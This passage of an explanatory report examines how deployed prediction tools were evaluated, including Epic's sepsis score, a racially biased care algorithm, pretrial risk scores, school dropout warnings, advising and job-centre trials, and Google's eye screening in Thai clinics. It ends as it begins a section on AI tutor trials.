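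Other remedies try to direct attention to the riskiest cases. The nudge in Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* shows physicians the model's overall accuracy and adds a colour-coded confidence signal to each case. This could work if the signal is reliable, but a confident signal on a wrong answer might reassure people as much as a misleading citation does. In earlier experiments, many of them in aviation, people followed bad advice less often when they were accountable for the accuracy of their decisions. Training also made people act on wrong advice less often, but it did not reduce the number of problems they missed because the system had raised no alarm.

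Showing reviewers a system's predictions can do very little harm when the system is rarely wrong. In a randomised trial of an AI tool for lung pathology, *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports that pathologists' accuracy got worse with the tool in 32 of 5,264 observations (0.6%) and improved more often. Twelve of the 32 met a strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong prediction. The 0.6% rate was low largely because the tool displayed only 120 wrong predictions in total, and it would probably be higher at a hospital where the tool made more mistakes.

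Older experiments found that people monitor a system less closely the more reliable it has been. The dermatology assistant was wrong in one case in eight, and its users knew that researchers were studying their answers. In ordinary work, a reviewer may approve hundreds of correct results before meeting a wrong one. Studies could therefore underestimate how often reviewers miss errors. They could also overestimate it, because a doctor on a ward can examine the patient again, order another test or ask a colleague, while a participant with a written case usually cannot.

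## Independent accuracy checks of tools already in use

When a tool is in everyday use, the software stores its scores, and the hospital or court later records what happened to the people it scored. Researchers who had no part in building the tool can compare the two to learn how accurate the scores were for ordinary cases, although they cannot introduce a fault on purpose or hold anything constant. The best-studied example is a score for sepsis, in which a severe reaction to an infection causes the organs to begin failing.

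### The first version of the Epic sepsis score

Early antibiotics and fluids save lives in sepsis, but its first signs can have many other causes. Epic Systems sells the electronic records software that many American hospitals use, and in 2018 it released an optional sepsis score for those hospitals. The score ran from 0 to 100, and the software recalculated it every 15 or 20 minutes. Epic had fitted the formula to data from patients at three health organisations. It reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83 and suggested that hospitals set the alert threshold between 5 and 8.

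Hundreds of hospitals were using the score by the time Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, checked it on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals. They found an AUROC of 0.63. Their counts for alerts at a score of 6 or more give this table:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
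| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| All | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The software sent alerts on 18% of all patients but missed 67% of those with sepsis. About one in eight patients with an alert had sepsis, 843 in total. Doctors were already treating many of them, so they learned less from the alerts than that rate suggests. Only 183 of the 843 had not received antibiotics in time, or one for every 38 patients with an alert.

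Results elsewhere were similar. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined three studies of the score, covering 11 sites, and found an average AUROC of 0.65, with a margin of error from 0.61 to 0.70. Two of the studies come from Michigan and cover overlapping periods, so they are not fully independent. But the third covers nine hospitals, and the score's AUROC was below Epic's range at all of them.

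The sepsis score's gap is not typical of Epic's products. Patel and colleagues found an average AUROC of 0.79 for Epic's score for deteriorating ward patients, against 0.80 in Epic's own tests. The readmission score averaged 0.70, against 0.73. The end-of-life score did much worse outside Epic's test sites, at 0.76 against 0.89. The sepsis score's problem must therefore be more specific than a vendor's optimism.

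### Why the first version did so much worse than reported

Epic and the Michigan researchers reported different accuracy partly because they measured different things. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said in IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a news item from the university's health policy institute, that Epic had identified sepsis by billing codes. Hospitals and departments bill differently, so the codes are an unreliable record of who had sepsis. Epic had also defined the start of sepsis as the time when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. In effect, Singh said, Epic had trained the model to predict the cases that clinicians noticed, when they noticed them. He added that Epic's analysis was not wrong, given its definitions. This is specification mismatch, because a hospital wants to be alerted to cases its doctors have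 not yet noticed.

A later study by Cull and colleagues fits this explanation. It used diagnosis codes to define sepsis and found an AUROC of 0.83 for the first version, the top of Epic's range (cited in Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026, *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*).

The model's inputs caused a related problem. According to the Healthcare IT News interview *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research on its sepsis early warning*, the model used 50 variables, including medication orders. An order for antibiotics is a strong clue that a patient has sepsis, because it means a doctor already suspects an infection. Researchers call this label leakage. The model looks accurate because its inputs reflect the doctor's suspicion, but an alert based on them comes too late to tell the doctor anything new.

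Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) measured how much this mattered in 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*. They repeatedly calculated accuracy from each patient's highest remaining score, discarding more of the later scores each time.

| Scores included | AUROC | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
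| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the first sign that a clinician suspected it | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The signs that sepsis was suspected were orders for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a test for lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen. In 85% of sepsis cases, at least one of these orders came before the patient met the formal criteria. A hospital that tested the score on all its data would have got 0.87 and might have been satisfied with that result.

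Label leakage does not account for the whole drop, because less information is also available early in a stay. To separate the two effects, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that used no clinicians' orders, and its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. The Epic score's AUROC fell further, from 0.62 to 0.47. An AUROC of 0.47 means that patients with sepsis tended to score slightly lower than the rest. The method may have contributed to this, since patients who never developed sepsis often had days to reach a high score, while many sepsis patients had only the few hours before the first order. Nobody outside Epic has refitted the model without antibiotics, so the exact share of the drop caused by leakage is unknown.

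Late alerts were also a problem in Houston. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) examined 145,885 visits to two county emergency departments. PPV was 31.4% when any alert during a visit in which the patient had sepsis counted as correct, but 7.6% when sepsis had to begin within six hours after the alert. The median warning time was zero minutes, because half of the alerts for patients with sepsis came after it had begun.

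The score's accuracy also varied between hospitals, with AUROCs from 0.54 to 0.72 across the nine in Patel and colleagues' review. The two hospitals with the lowest AUROCs had the most sepsis, at about 12% of stays, compared with 4% to 5% at the two with the highest. Malcom, in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, reports that the score also did worse where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once. These traits tend to occur together at large referral hospitals, and nine hospitals are too few to tell which one matters. But a formula fitted at three organisations evidently did not suit all patients elsewhere, as one would expect under distribution shift.

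### What changed in version 2

Epic released a new version in 2022. Documents described in STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms* show changes on all three points. Epic began recommending that hospitals train the model on their own data before use, adopted Sepsis-3, a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins, and made the model rely less on antibiotic orders. In outline, a patient has sepsis under Sepsis-3 if clinicians order a culture and antibiotics and organ function worsens around the same time. Epic's spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review, in *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, that Sepsis-3 did not exist when the company developed its first model.

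Wang and colleagues write that Epic stopped selling its one-size-fits-all model after the criticism. By August 2025, 95 health organisations with 731 hospitals were using version 2, but more than 100 organisations still used version 1, according to figures Epic gave to Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026). Their *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* is the largest check of version 2 so far. It covers 227,091 hospital and emergency visits at four health systems, each of which had tuned the model on its own past patients.

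To compare the sites fairly, the researchers found the threshold at each one that caught 60% of sepsis cases.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| PPV, counting each visit once | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Scores above the threshold per true alarm, sepsis within 4 hours | 69 | 60 | 24 | 43 |

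Version 2 did better than version 1 at every site and every threshold. The fair comparison for version 2 is version 1 on the same visits, where version 1 had an AUROC between 0.65 and 0.84, depending on the site. Version 2's AUROC of 0.82 at Michigan is not comparable with the 0.63 from 2021, because the new study includes emergency visits that ended without admission and defines sepsis differently.

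The thresholds differ widely. A score of 20 would trigger an alert at Michigan but not at the other three. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases, and if Emory had used Michigan's, it would have had many more false alarms. A hospital has to test the model on its own patients to choose a threshold. It cannot simply pick the level of risk that deserves attention, because a score of 20 does not mean a 20% risk. The base rate also affects PPV. MetroHealth had the best AUROC but a lower PPV than Oregon, where sepsis was more than three times as common.

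The researchers calculated the 60% sensitivity after excluding patients who developed sepsis in the first hour, before having a blood count, because Epic advises against relying on scores from that hour without one. This removed 10% of sepsis cases at Emory and 30% at Michigan, so the threshold of 14 caught about 42% of all Michigan's sepsis cases.

Version 2 seems to depend much less on what doctors already suspect. When Wong, Currey and colleagues used only the scores up to the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, the AUROC dropped by 0.01 to 0.03. In the cases it caught, the model warned a median of 1.4 hours before that order at Emory and 7.1 hours before it at Michigan, with the other sites in between. Dutta and colleagues tested a locally trained version on 198,494 visits in the Mass General Brigham system in Massachusetts. When they cut off the scores at the first antibiotic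 or culture order, they found no drop in AUROC under Sepsis-3 and at most a small one under two other definitions. When they cut off the scores at the first lactate order, the AUROC under Sepsis-3 fell from 0.89 to 0.75. In their discussion, they describe the model as remaining accurate before clinicians recognise sepsis, which seems too generous given the lactate result.

Local training may not explain most of the improvement. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested version 2 without tuning at three hospitals near Boston and got an AUROC of 0.86, in the middle of the range for the tuned sites. None of these studies compared the tuned and untuned versions on the same patients, so this evidence is only suggestive.

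### A definition of sepsis that depends on what doctors do

Sepsis-3 has its own weakness as a standard for judging alerts, because a patient can meet the definition only if someone tests or treats them for infection. If the doctors and the software both miss a case, the standard therefore counts the missing alert as correct. And if an alert prompts a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, those orders help the patient meet the definition, which makes the alert more likely to count as correct.

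Wong, Currey and colleagues acknowledge this but think the effect was small, because the recorded rate of sepsis did not change when version 2 arrived. This is only partly reassuring, since all four sites had already been using version 1 alerts, which could have influenced the earlier rate in the same way. The two studies around Boston provide better evidence. The hospitals there ran version 2 in silent mode, calculating scores without showing them to anyone, so doctors could not react to alerts. The AUROCs were 0.86 and 0.89, similar to those at the sites where doctors could react.

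The choice of definition also affects the results directly. Dutta and colleagues applied three definitions to the same visits and the same scores:

| Definition | Main use | Visits with sepsis | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Research | 5,832 | 0.89 |
| SEP-1 | Reports on hospital quality | 2,366 | 0.94 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health statistics | 3,881 | 0.85 |

The model ranked patients best under SEP-1, but at every threshold a larger share of its alerts was correct under Sepsis-3, the definition it was trained on and the one that counts the most cases. Two hospitals could judge the tool differently from the same data if one bought it to improve its official quality figures and the other bought it to find infections early.

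### Counting patients and counting scores

At Michigan, 13% of patients who crossed the threshold developed sepsis, or about one in eight, but only one in 69 scores above the threshold came within the four hours before sepsis began. The second figure is lower because it counts each score rather than each patient and limits the time window.

In an invented example, a patient develops sepsis 24 hours after she arrives. The software scores her every 15 minutes, 96 times in all, and her scores are above the threshold from hour 12 to hour 21. If researchers count patients, she is one true case, detected 12 hours early. If they count scores, a high score is correct only when sepsis begins within the next four hours. Only the last four of her 36 high scores meet that test, and the other 32 are false alarms. The 12 low scores in the three hours before sepsis count as misses, so sensitivity for her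 is 4 in 16, or 25%. A patient who never gets sepsis can add far more false alarms. If his score stays high for three days, he counts as one false alarm by patient but 288 by score.

This explains why sensitivity in the four-site study was 60% when counted by patient but only 25% to 44% when counted by score. The number of high scores needed to find one true alarm also depends on the time horizon. It is 21 to 35 if sepsis may begin within 12 hours instead of four, and four to eight if it may begin at any time during the rest of the stay. These are counts of scores, not of people to examine, since many of the scores belong to the same patient.

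Tuttle and colleagues measured accuracy both by patient and by hour for 31,951 stays. By patient, the AUROC was 0.86, with six false alerts for every true one. For each hour of the stay, they took the patient's highest score from the past two hours and checked whether sepsis began in the next eight. The average AUROC for this hourly measure was 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one.

They argue that the usual method overstates the model's accuracy. For a patient with sepsis, the analyst looks only at the hours just before it began, which nobody could have identified at the time, and ignores earlier false alarms. Patients without sepsis often go home within hours, so they have little chance to trigger a false alarm. In the hour-by-hour calculation, the score has to distinguish between patients who are all still in hospital at the same point in their stay, and who are much more alike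 than a random pair of visitors to an emergency department.

Easy cases raised the AUROC considerably in Dutta and colleagues' study, where 68% of visits ended with the patient going home from the emergency department. The AUROC was 0.89 for all patients but 0.75 for those admitted from the emergency department. Easy cases probably also contribute to the differences between the four health systems, because the two with the highest AUROCs, Emory and MetroHealth, had the shortest typical visits, about five hours. Another reason, according to Wong, Currey and colleagues, is that more of the sepsis at those two sites began before or soon after arrival, and such sepsis is easier to predict than sepsis that develops on a ward.

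Wong, Currey and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.86 for individual scores, well above Tuttle and colleagues' 0.62. The sites in the Wong and Currey study had tuned the model. The study also pooled scores from all stages of a stay instead of averaging over separate hours, which brings back some of the easy comparisons.

Which count a hospital should use depends on what it does with the score. Counting patients is reasonable for a decision made once per stay, such as whether to add someone to a watch list. If every high score interrupts a nurse, counting scores is closer to what she experiences. Most hospitals would reduce the interruptions by muting further alerts for some hours after the first. Wong, Currey and colleagues recommend muting, but note that it reduces the number of alerts without making them more accurate. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute, the AUROC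 fell to 0.53, because early false alarms had silenced the alerts that would have come just before sepsis. Losing the later alert does little harm if a nurse examined the patient after the first one and kept monitoring him, but if she dismissed the first, the mute removes a second chance to catch his sepsis.

Even with these improvements, most alerts from version 2 are false. Dutta and colleagues found no threshold at which PPV exceeded 50%. Kamran and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that a PPV of 60% balances better decisions against too many interruptions. But checking a patient's pulse and temperature takes little effort, and missing sepsis can be fatal, so a hospital might reasonably accept four or five false alarms for each case found. It should be less willing to give antibiotics on the same evidence.

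### Comparing equally scored patients

In all these sepsis studies, researchers tested the model against a version of the outcome it was built to predict. Such a test cannot reveal that the outcome was a poor choice. Showing that requires a separate measure of what the decision-maker cares about, which Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) used in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*. They audited the software mentioned earlier that predicted patients' health costs to choose people for extra care.

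The company Optum sold the algorithm, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Common healthcare algorithm biased, reduces care for black patients*. The researchers had records from 2013 to 2015 for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients at one large health system. *Research Insights*, a summary by the health research foundation NIHCM, explains that the data were unusual because they included both insurance claims, which allowed the researchers to reproduce each patient's score, and medical records, which showed how ill the patient was.

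The researchers grouped patients by score and, within each group, compared the number of chronic conditions and various test results in Black and White patients. If the score measured need, Black and White patients with the same score should have been about equally ill on average, but they were not. Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* reports that among patients with very high scores, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than White patients.

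The cause was the use of cost as a stand-in for need. Black patients got less care for the same illness. According to Scientific American, even when spending was equal, a larger share of the money for Black patients went to events such as emergency visits for diabetes, which suggests that their illness was less well controlled. Comparing predicted costs with actual costs would not have revealed any of this, however large the sample.

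Comparing the selected group with the patient population would also have failed to show that the algorithm selected too few Black patients. They made up 17.7% of those it picked for extra help and 12.3% of the patients in the study, so they appeared overrepresented. If it had selected patients by how ill they were, 46.5% of those selected would have been Black.

Obermeyer and colleagues took the result to the manufacturer, which found the same bias in its own national data on more than 3.5 million patients. Together they tried changing what the model predicted. Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias* reports that combining predicted costs with the predicted number of a patient's active chronic conditions reduced bias by 86% on one measure. PBS's *Widely used algorithm for follow-up care in hospitals is racially biased* gives the reduction as 84%, starting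 from nearly 50,000 chronic conditions among Black patients that the original scores had not reflected.

The count of chronic conditions is itself a proxy, because it includes only conditions that doctors have diagnosed. People with poor access to care probably have more undiagnosed conditions, in which case the true gap would be wider than the audit showed. Using test results partly addresses this, because a high blood sugar reading does not depend on a doctor's opinion, though someone still has to order the test. The audit also measured only how ill people were, not how much the programme would have helped them. Raising the share of Black patients to 46.5% would direct more help to the sickest, but the figure is not an estimate of improved health.

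### A pretrial score in a county with little violent reoffending

A score can have a sensible target and rank people in roughly the right order, yet still badly mislead decision-makers about the risk. American judges consult the Public Safety Assessment when deciding whether to release a defendant before trial. Arnold Ventures, a philanthropic organisation, launched it in 2012 as a ready-made tool for any jurisdiction, after its researchers had analysed nearly 750,000 cases from 300 jurisdictions. One of its outputs is a flag for defendants it rates as high risk for violence.

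Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago, adopted the tool in 2015. *How a Tool to Help Judges May Be Leading Them Astray* (2019), published by The Appeal, a criminal justice news outlet, compared the county's figures for October 2017 to December 2018 with figures from the tool's development.

| Outcome among released defendants | Development data | Cook County |
|---|---|---|
| New violent crime, among those flagged for violence | 7% | under 1% |
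| Any new crime, among those with the highest score for it | 55% | 24% |

The Appeal puts the county's rate for violence at less than a tenth of the original rate. About 1% of flagged defendants faced a new violent charge, compared with 0.5% of the others, so the flag carried some information. But a judge who sees a warning of violence is unlikely to think that the defendant has a 99% chance of not facing a new violent charge. Nearly all defendants whom the tool rated as high risk went to jail, at least until they could pay bail, and more than half of them stayed there until their cases ended.

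The obvious explanation is distribution shift, with a much lower base rate in Cook County than in the development data. The gap could also arise because the county counted new charges while the development figures counted rearrests, and not every arrest leads to a charge. Both sets of figures also cover only people whom judges released. If Cook County judges were good at detaining the dangerous defendants, those released would look safer than the flagged group as a whole. Suppose judges released half of the flagged defendants and 1% of those were charged with a violent crime. For the whole group to reach 7%, 13% of the detained half would have had to be charged with one if released. The county's records cannot rule that out, which is another instance of the selective labels problem.

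New Jersey's court administration partly attributed the wide variation in results between places to different release rates. New Jersey releases 96% of defendants, and police there rearrested 14% of those in the highest risk category for violent crimes. Kentucky releases 69%, and police there rearrested 3% of flagged defendants. But Cook County released 84% and had a lower rate of violence than Kentucky, so release rates cannot fully explain the variation.

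Arnold Ventures replied that the tool's "focus and functionality remain consistent" wherever a court uses it, and that each jurisdiction can consider local factors when setting conditions for each risk level. The formula was consistent, but that does not answer the complaint, because the risk at a given score varied from place to place. Matthew DeMichele, who led the Kentucky study, suggested regularly recalibrating the scores to local results. This would correct the risk each level represents without changing how defendants are ranked. He also pointed out that many places do not collect the data needed to do this, and doubted that many judges know how often defendants in their own courts fail to appear.

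Without such updates, reforms can make a once-accurate tool inaccurate. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a research group that studies technology and civil rights, calls the results "zombie predictions". Text-message reminders can reduce missed court dates by as much as a quarter, so a tool built on data from before the reminders will overestimate the chance that people fail to appear. Kentucky's error was in its training materials for court staff, which stated that flagged defendants were 17 times as likely to commit violence. The state's own study had found that 3% of them did, compared with 1% of defendants overall. The court system called the 17-times figure an error after The Appeal asked about it.

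### Accuracy and benefit

Outsiders compared scores with outcomes for the same people and found that a sepsis alert mostly reflected what doctors were already doing, a care programme ranked patients by the wrong quantity, and a warning of violence was nearly always false. All three tools were already in wide use. In principle, anyone with access to the records could have made these checks earlier.

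None of these checks measured whether the tool helped anyone. Wong, Currey and colleagues state that they did not design their study to evaluate the effect on deaths, and the silent tests of version 2 could not have affected them. Evidence on whether version 1 helps is limited and mixed. Kamran and colleagues cite a study by Burgin and colleagues in which patients with sepsis got antibiotics no sooner when their hospital used the score. But Cull and colleagues reported that the odds of dying in hospital from sepsis fell by 44% after their hospital introduced alerts based on the score.

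That would be remarkable for such a weak predictor, and Dutta and colleagues doubt it. The study used billing codes to identify patients and compared those treated before and after the change. During a campaign against sepsis, staff look harder for it and record milder cases, which can lower the death rate without saving any lives. If a hospital records 100 severe cases and 20 deaths one year, and the next year records the same numbers plus 50 mild cases with no deaths, its death rate falls from 20% to 13%.

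Still, a poor AUROC doesn't prove that the alerts were useless, because even inaccurate alerts might make staff think of sepsis more often. An accurate alert also changes nothing if the doctor has already ordered antibiotics. To find out whether the alerts helped, researchers need to compare these patients with similar patients whose doctors did not have the tool.

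## Trials and field studies of whether using a tool helps

Assigning a tool at random is the surest way to get similar groups with and without it, because chance spreads other differences about evenly between them, including those nobody recorded. If an organisation has already given the tool to everyone, researchers have to look for a comparison within its ordinary use.

### A dropout warning in Wisconsin

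Wisconsin's education department launched its Dropout Early Warning System in 2012. Each year the software estimates the chance that each pupil in grades 5 to 8 will finish high school on time, using more than 40 facts such as test scores, family income and school size. Schools see this score and a label of low, moderate or high risk. The department advises, but does not require, schools to attend to high-risk pupils first.

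Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023), in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, checked the scores of about 215,000 pupils. The system ranked them fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.80. About 97% of pupils labelled low-risk graduated on time, compared with 83% of the moderate group and fewer than 70% of the high-risk group. But among pupils with an 80% chance of graduating on time, White pupils scored about 0.35 and other pupils about 0.6, so a school that started with the lowest scores would have reached these White pupils first.

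The researchers estimated the effect on graduation with a regression discontinuity design, which compares pupils just on either side of the cut-off between two labels. A pupil with a predicted 75% chance of graduating is labelled high risk and one with a 76% chance is labelled moderate risk, although the two are practically alike. If the high-risk label brings effective help, pupils just below the cut-off should graduate at a higher rate than pupils just above it. The researchers fitted one line to the graduation rates on each side and measured the gap between the lines at the cut-off.

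Labelling pupils high-risk instead of moderate-risk raised on-time graduation by an estimated 4.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2.0 to 11.6). Labelling them moderate-risk instead of low-risk raised it by an estimated 2.2 points (−2.7 to 7.1). The labels may therefore have had no effect or helped a great deal. The main estimate is imprecise because only 1,888 pupils were close enough to the cut-off to be included. With four times as many pupils, the interval would be half as wide and would exclude zero if the estimate were still 4.8 points.

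Even a clear jump at the cut-off would be hard to interpret. If counsellors moved time from pupils just above the cut-off to pupils just below it, those below might gain 2.4 points and those above lose 2.4, producing a gap of 4.8 points with no overall benefit. If counsellors helped both groups equally, there would be no gap, however useful the system was. The method also provides little evidence about pupils far below the cut-off, who are in the most trouble.

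Perdomo and colleagues suggest that schools may lack the guidance and resources to help labelled pupils effectively, and doubt that identifying those pupils was the main difficulty. Five of Wisconsin's more than 500 high schools account for 10% of its dropouts. The researchers trained a model only on data about schools and districts. Of the 11% of pupils it rated most at risk, 68% graduated on time, compared with 61% of those chosen by a model that also used data about individual pupils. Perdomo told the technology news outlet The Markup (2023) that targeting whole schools is "much more actionable". A state can give a school smaller classes or better buildings, but it cannot give these to a single pupil.

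The researchers assume that help does as much for a pupil with a 68% chance as for one with a 61% chance. That is plausible, but nobody has measured it. The school-based list also leaves out struggling pupils in good districts, though the researchers expect staff there to have more time for them.

### Advisers who acted on the data at Georgia State

Ithaka S+R's *MAAPS Advising Experiment* reports the six-year results of a trial at 11 American public universities that tested the effect of providing extra staff along with the data. In 2016 the evaluators randomly assigned about 10,500 students, all from low-income families or the first in their family to attend university, to ordinary advising either alone or with a dedicated adviser. Most of these advisers started with 150 students or fewer, far below the usual number.

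The advisers helped each student plan which courses to take and in what order. Software alerted them when a student strayed from the path that successful students had taken, and they contacted the student without waiting for a request. At Georgia State University, advisers recorded more than 20 contacts per student over four years, of which students initiated fewer than one on average. Nearly all students met their adviser in person during the first year, and about half had their course plan reviewed in each of the first three years.

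At Georgia State, 68% of students with a dedicated adviser graduated within six years, compared with 61% of the others. Across all 11 universities, the figure was 70% in both groups. If the programme had no effect anywhere, a difference as statistically striking as Georgia State's would still occur at one or more of 11 sites about 18% of the time. Luck is therefore a possible explanation, but there are also reasons to expect a better result there. Georgia State had designed the programme on the model of its own advising system, and it continued after the other universities stopped in 2019. (The report gives both 2020 and 2022 as the end date.)

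Elsewhere, the programme often did not fit how universities were already organised. Eight universities added the new adviser but kept the departmental one, so students were unsure whom to ask and mostly preferred the adviser they knew. A few had no working alert system for the first half of the trial. At others, the software stored warnings without sending them to anyone, or advisers had to combine warnings from several systems by hand. Georgia State's advisers did not contact students more often than advisers elsewhere, but Ithaka S+R credit the university with better alerts and support services.

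The gain at Georgia State was concentrated among Black students, whose graduation rate rose from 55% to 70%, while the rate for other students barely changed. Black students had an average of 47 recorded interventions, compared with 42 for other students, but that difference looks too small to explain the whole gap in improvement.

Students in Georgia State's comparison group also had advisers who used data and contacted them first, though less intensively. The 7-point difference therefore estimates the effect of more adviser time at a university that already has good alerts, not the value of prediction by itself. Wisconsin's system provided warnings, but schools had to find the time to act on them.

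### Job-centre staff who ignored the advice

A tool can also fail because staff do not use it. In 2005 the Swiss government tried out software that advised caseworkers on which programme, if any, to offer each unemployed person. It estimated how many months of stable work the person would have in the next year under each option, not just their risk of staying unemployed. In one example, the forecast was 6.7 months with no programme, 6.1 after computer training and 2.7 after a job-search course.

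In 21 job centres, Behncke, Frölich and Lechner (2009, *Targeting Labour Market Programmes*) randomly gave 146 caseworkers access to the forecasts and withheld them from 137 others. They randomised caseworkers rather than jobseekers because a caseworker who saw forecasts for some clients might apply what he learned to the rest. They also calculated forecasts for the comparison group without showing them to anyone, so they could count how often those caseworkers made the recommended choice by coincidence.

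| | Caseworkers with forecasts | Caseworkers without |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the programme with the highest forecast | 12% | 12% |
| Chose any programme in the group marked as best | 29% | 29% |

Caseworkers opened the forecasts for only 37% of the jobseekers they could have checked, and 21 caseworkers never opened any. Opening a forecast did not reliably change a caseworker's choice. The researchers ruled out that caseworkers already agreed with the software, because their usual choices differed clearly from its recommendations.

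One explanation is that caseworkers trusted their own judgement more than the software. Another is that they feared losing their freedom to decide if the government introduced the system nationwide. They may also have had different goals. Swiss law gives priority to a quick return to work, but in a survey only about 25% of caseworkers named this as their main aim for low-skilled clients. About 40% mainly wanted to improve the client's personal situation, which the software did not address.

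Since nobody followed the advice, the trial could not show whether it was good. Even if caseworkers had followed some of it, low use would have made a real benefit hard to detect. If they had changed their choice for a third of the 37% of jobseekers whose forecasts they opened, and each change had added a month of work, the average gain over all jobseekers would have been 0.37 × 0.33 × 1 month, or less than four days.

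Requiring staff to follow a tool avoids this problem but creates others. The American scheme described earlier, which sends people to employment services in order of their score, leaves staff little choice. Behncke and colleagues cite a randomised evaluation in Kentucky in which the scheme shortened benefit payments by 2.2 weeks. The evaluation measured the effect of the whole scheme, including the obligation to attend, so it does not show that the score selected the right people. Removing discretion also prevents caseworkers from using what they know about a client's motivation or personality.

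### Eye screening in Thai clinics

Nurses in Thailand wanted the help that Google's eye-screening system offered, but their clinics did not suit it. Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness if doctors do not catch the damage early. Thailand has about 4.5 million people with diabetes and 200 retinal specialists, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab*. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures to a specialist, who could take up to 10 weeks to reply. Google's system identified signs of disease with more than 90% accuracy and could in principle give a result in under 10 minutes.

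For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) watched nurses use the system in 11 clinics and interviewed them. This field study can show how the work changed, but it had no comparison group, so it cannot show how many patients were better or worse off.

Google's engineers had trained the model on high-quality images and set it to reject any picture below a certain standard. Nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the system rejected more than a fifth of the images. Staff then had to send the patient to a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was a burden for anyone without a car or paid time off. Some nurses believed the rejected pictures showed healthy eyes and the trip was unnecessary. They sometimes retook or edited pictures to get them accepted. The software also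 had to upload every image, so queues grew where the internet was slow. One nurse said her clinic had screened only 10 patients in the first two hours.

This is a context error, because the system did not fit the place or the workflow. Its accuracy figure could be correct and still be a poor measure of its usefulness if it counts only the pictures the system accepts. For example, if a clinic screens 100 patients, and the system rejects the pictures of 20 and is right about 95% of the other 80, only 76 of the 100 patients get a correct result.

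If the system accepted worse images, it might miss disease in them. The rejection rule was a sensible precaution, and the harm came from what the clinics did with rejected images. The team therefore had eye specialists review those images together with the patient's records before anyone referred the patient (Beede, 2020, *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*). The tool also let nurses tell patients about a positive result at once, and one nurse screened 1,000 patients on her own.

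A later study, *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, used the system at nine Thai primary care sites and gave referral advice on the spot. It excluded patients whose eyes nurses could not photograph. A commentary, *Artificial Intelligence Deployment Diabetic Retinopathy*, accepts that the system was accurate but lists important questions the study left open, including whether patients who hear the result immediately are more likely to go to the specialist.

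### Sepsis alerts, treatment and deaths

For sepsis, the most important outcome is survival. Liu and colleagues cite one early-warning system, described by Sendak and colleagues, that increased treatment. This is encouraging, but an alert that led doctors to give antibiotics to uninfected patients would also increase treatment. Liu and colleagues also cite before-and-after comparisons of another system by Boussina and colleagues, in which fewer patients died once the hospital had the tool. Cull and colleagues' result for Epic's score comes from the same kind of comparison.

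Before-and-after comparisons are distorted by the counting of milder cases, as described earlier, and also by other improvements that happened at the same time. Suppose the death rate from sepsis falls from 20% to 17% after a hospital installs an alert, while at similar hospitals without one it falls from 20% to 18%. The alert probably accounts for only 1 point of the 3-point drop. Hospitals also tend to install an alert as part of a wider campaign, with new training and new treatment rules, and even a comparison with other hospitals cannot separate the effects of those changes from the effect of the software.

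A randomised trial could show alerts for only half the patients, chosen at random, or introduce them ward by ward in random order. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the death rate from 20% to 18%, researchers would need about 6,000 patients with sepsis in each group. The total is nearly five times the number found in the Michigan check of Epic's score. If researchers assign whole wards, they need even more patients, because those on the same ward share doctors and routines. A change in how soon patients get antibiotics is much easier to detect, but faster treatment doesn't necessarily mean that more patients survive.

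### Two trials of AI tutors

In 2026, researchers reported quite different results from two randomised trials of AI tutors, which are chatbots that explain schoolwork and answer questions. They gave both effects in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores are spread. An improvement of 0.26 standard deviations would move a pupil from the middle of the class to about the 60th percentile.

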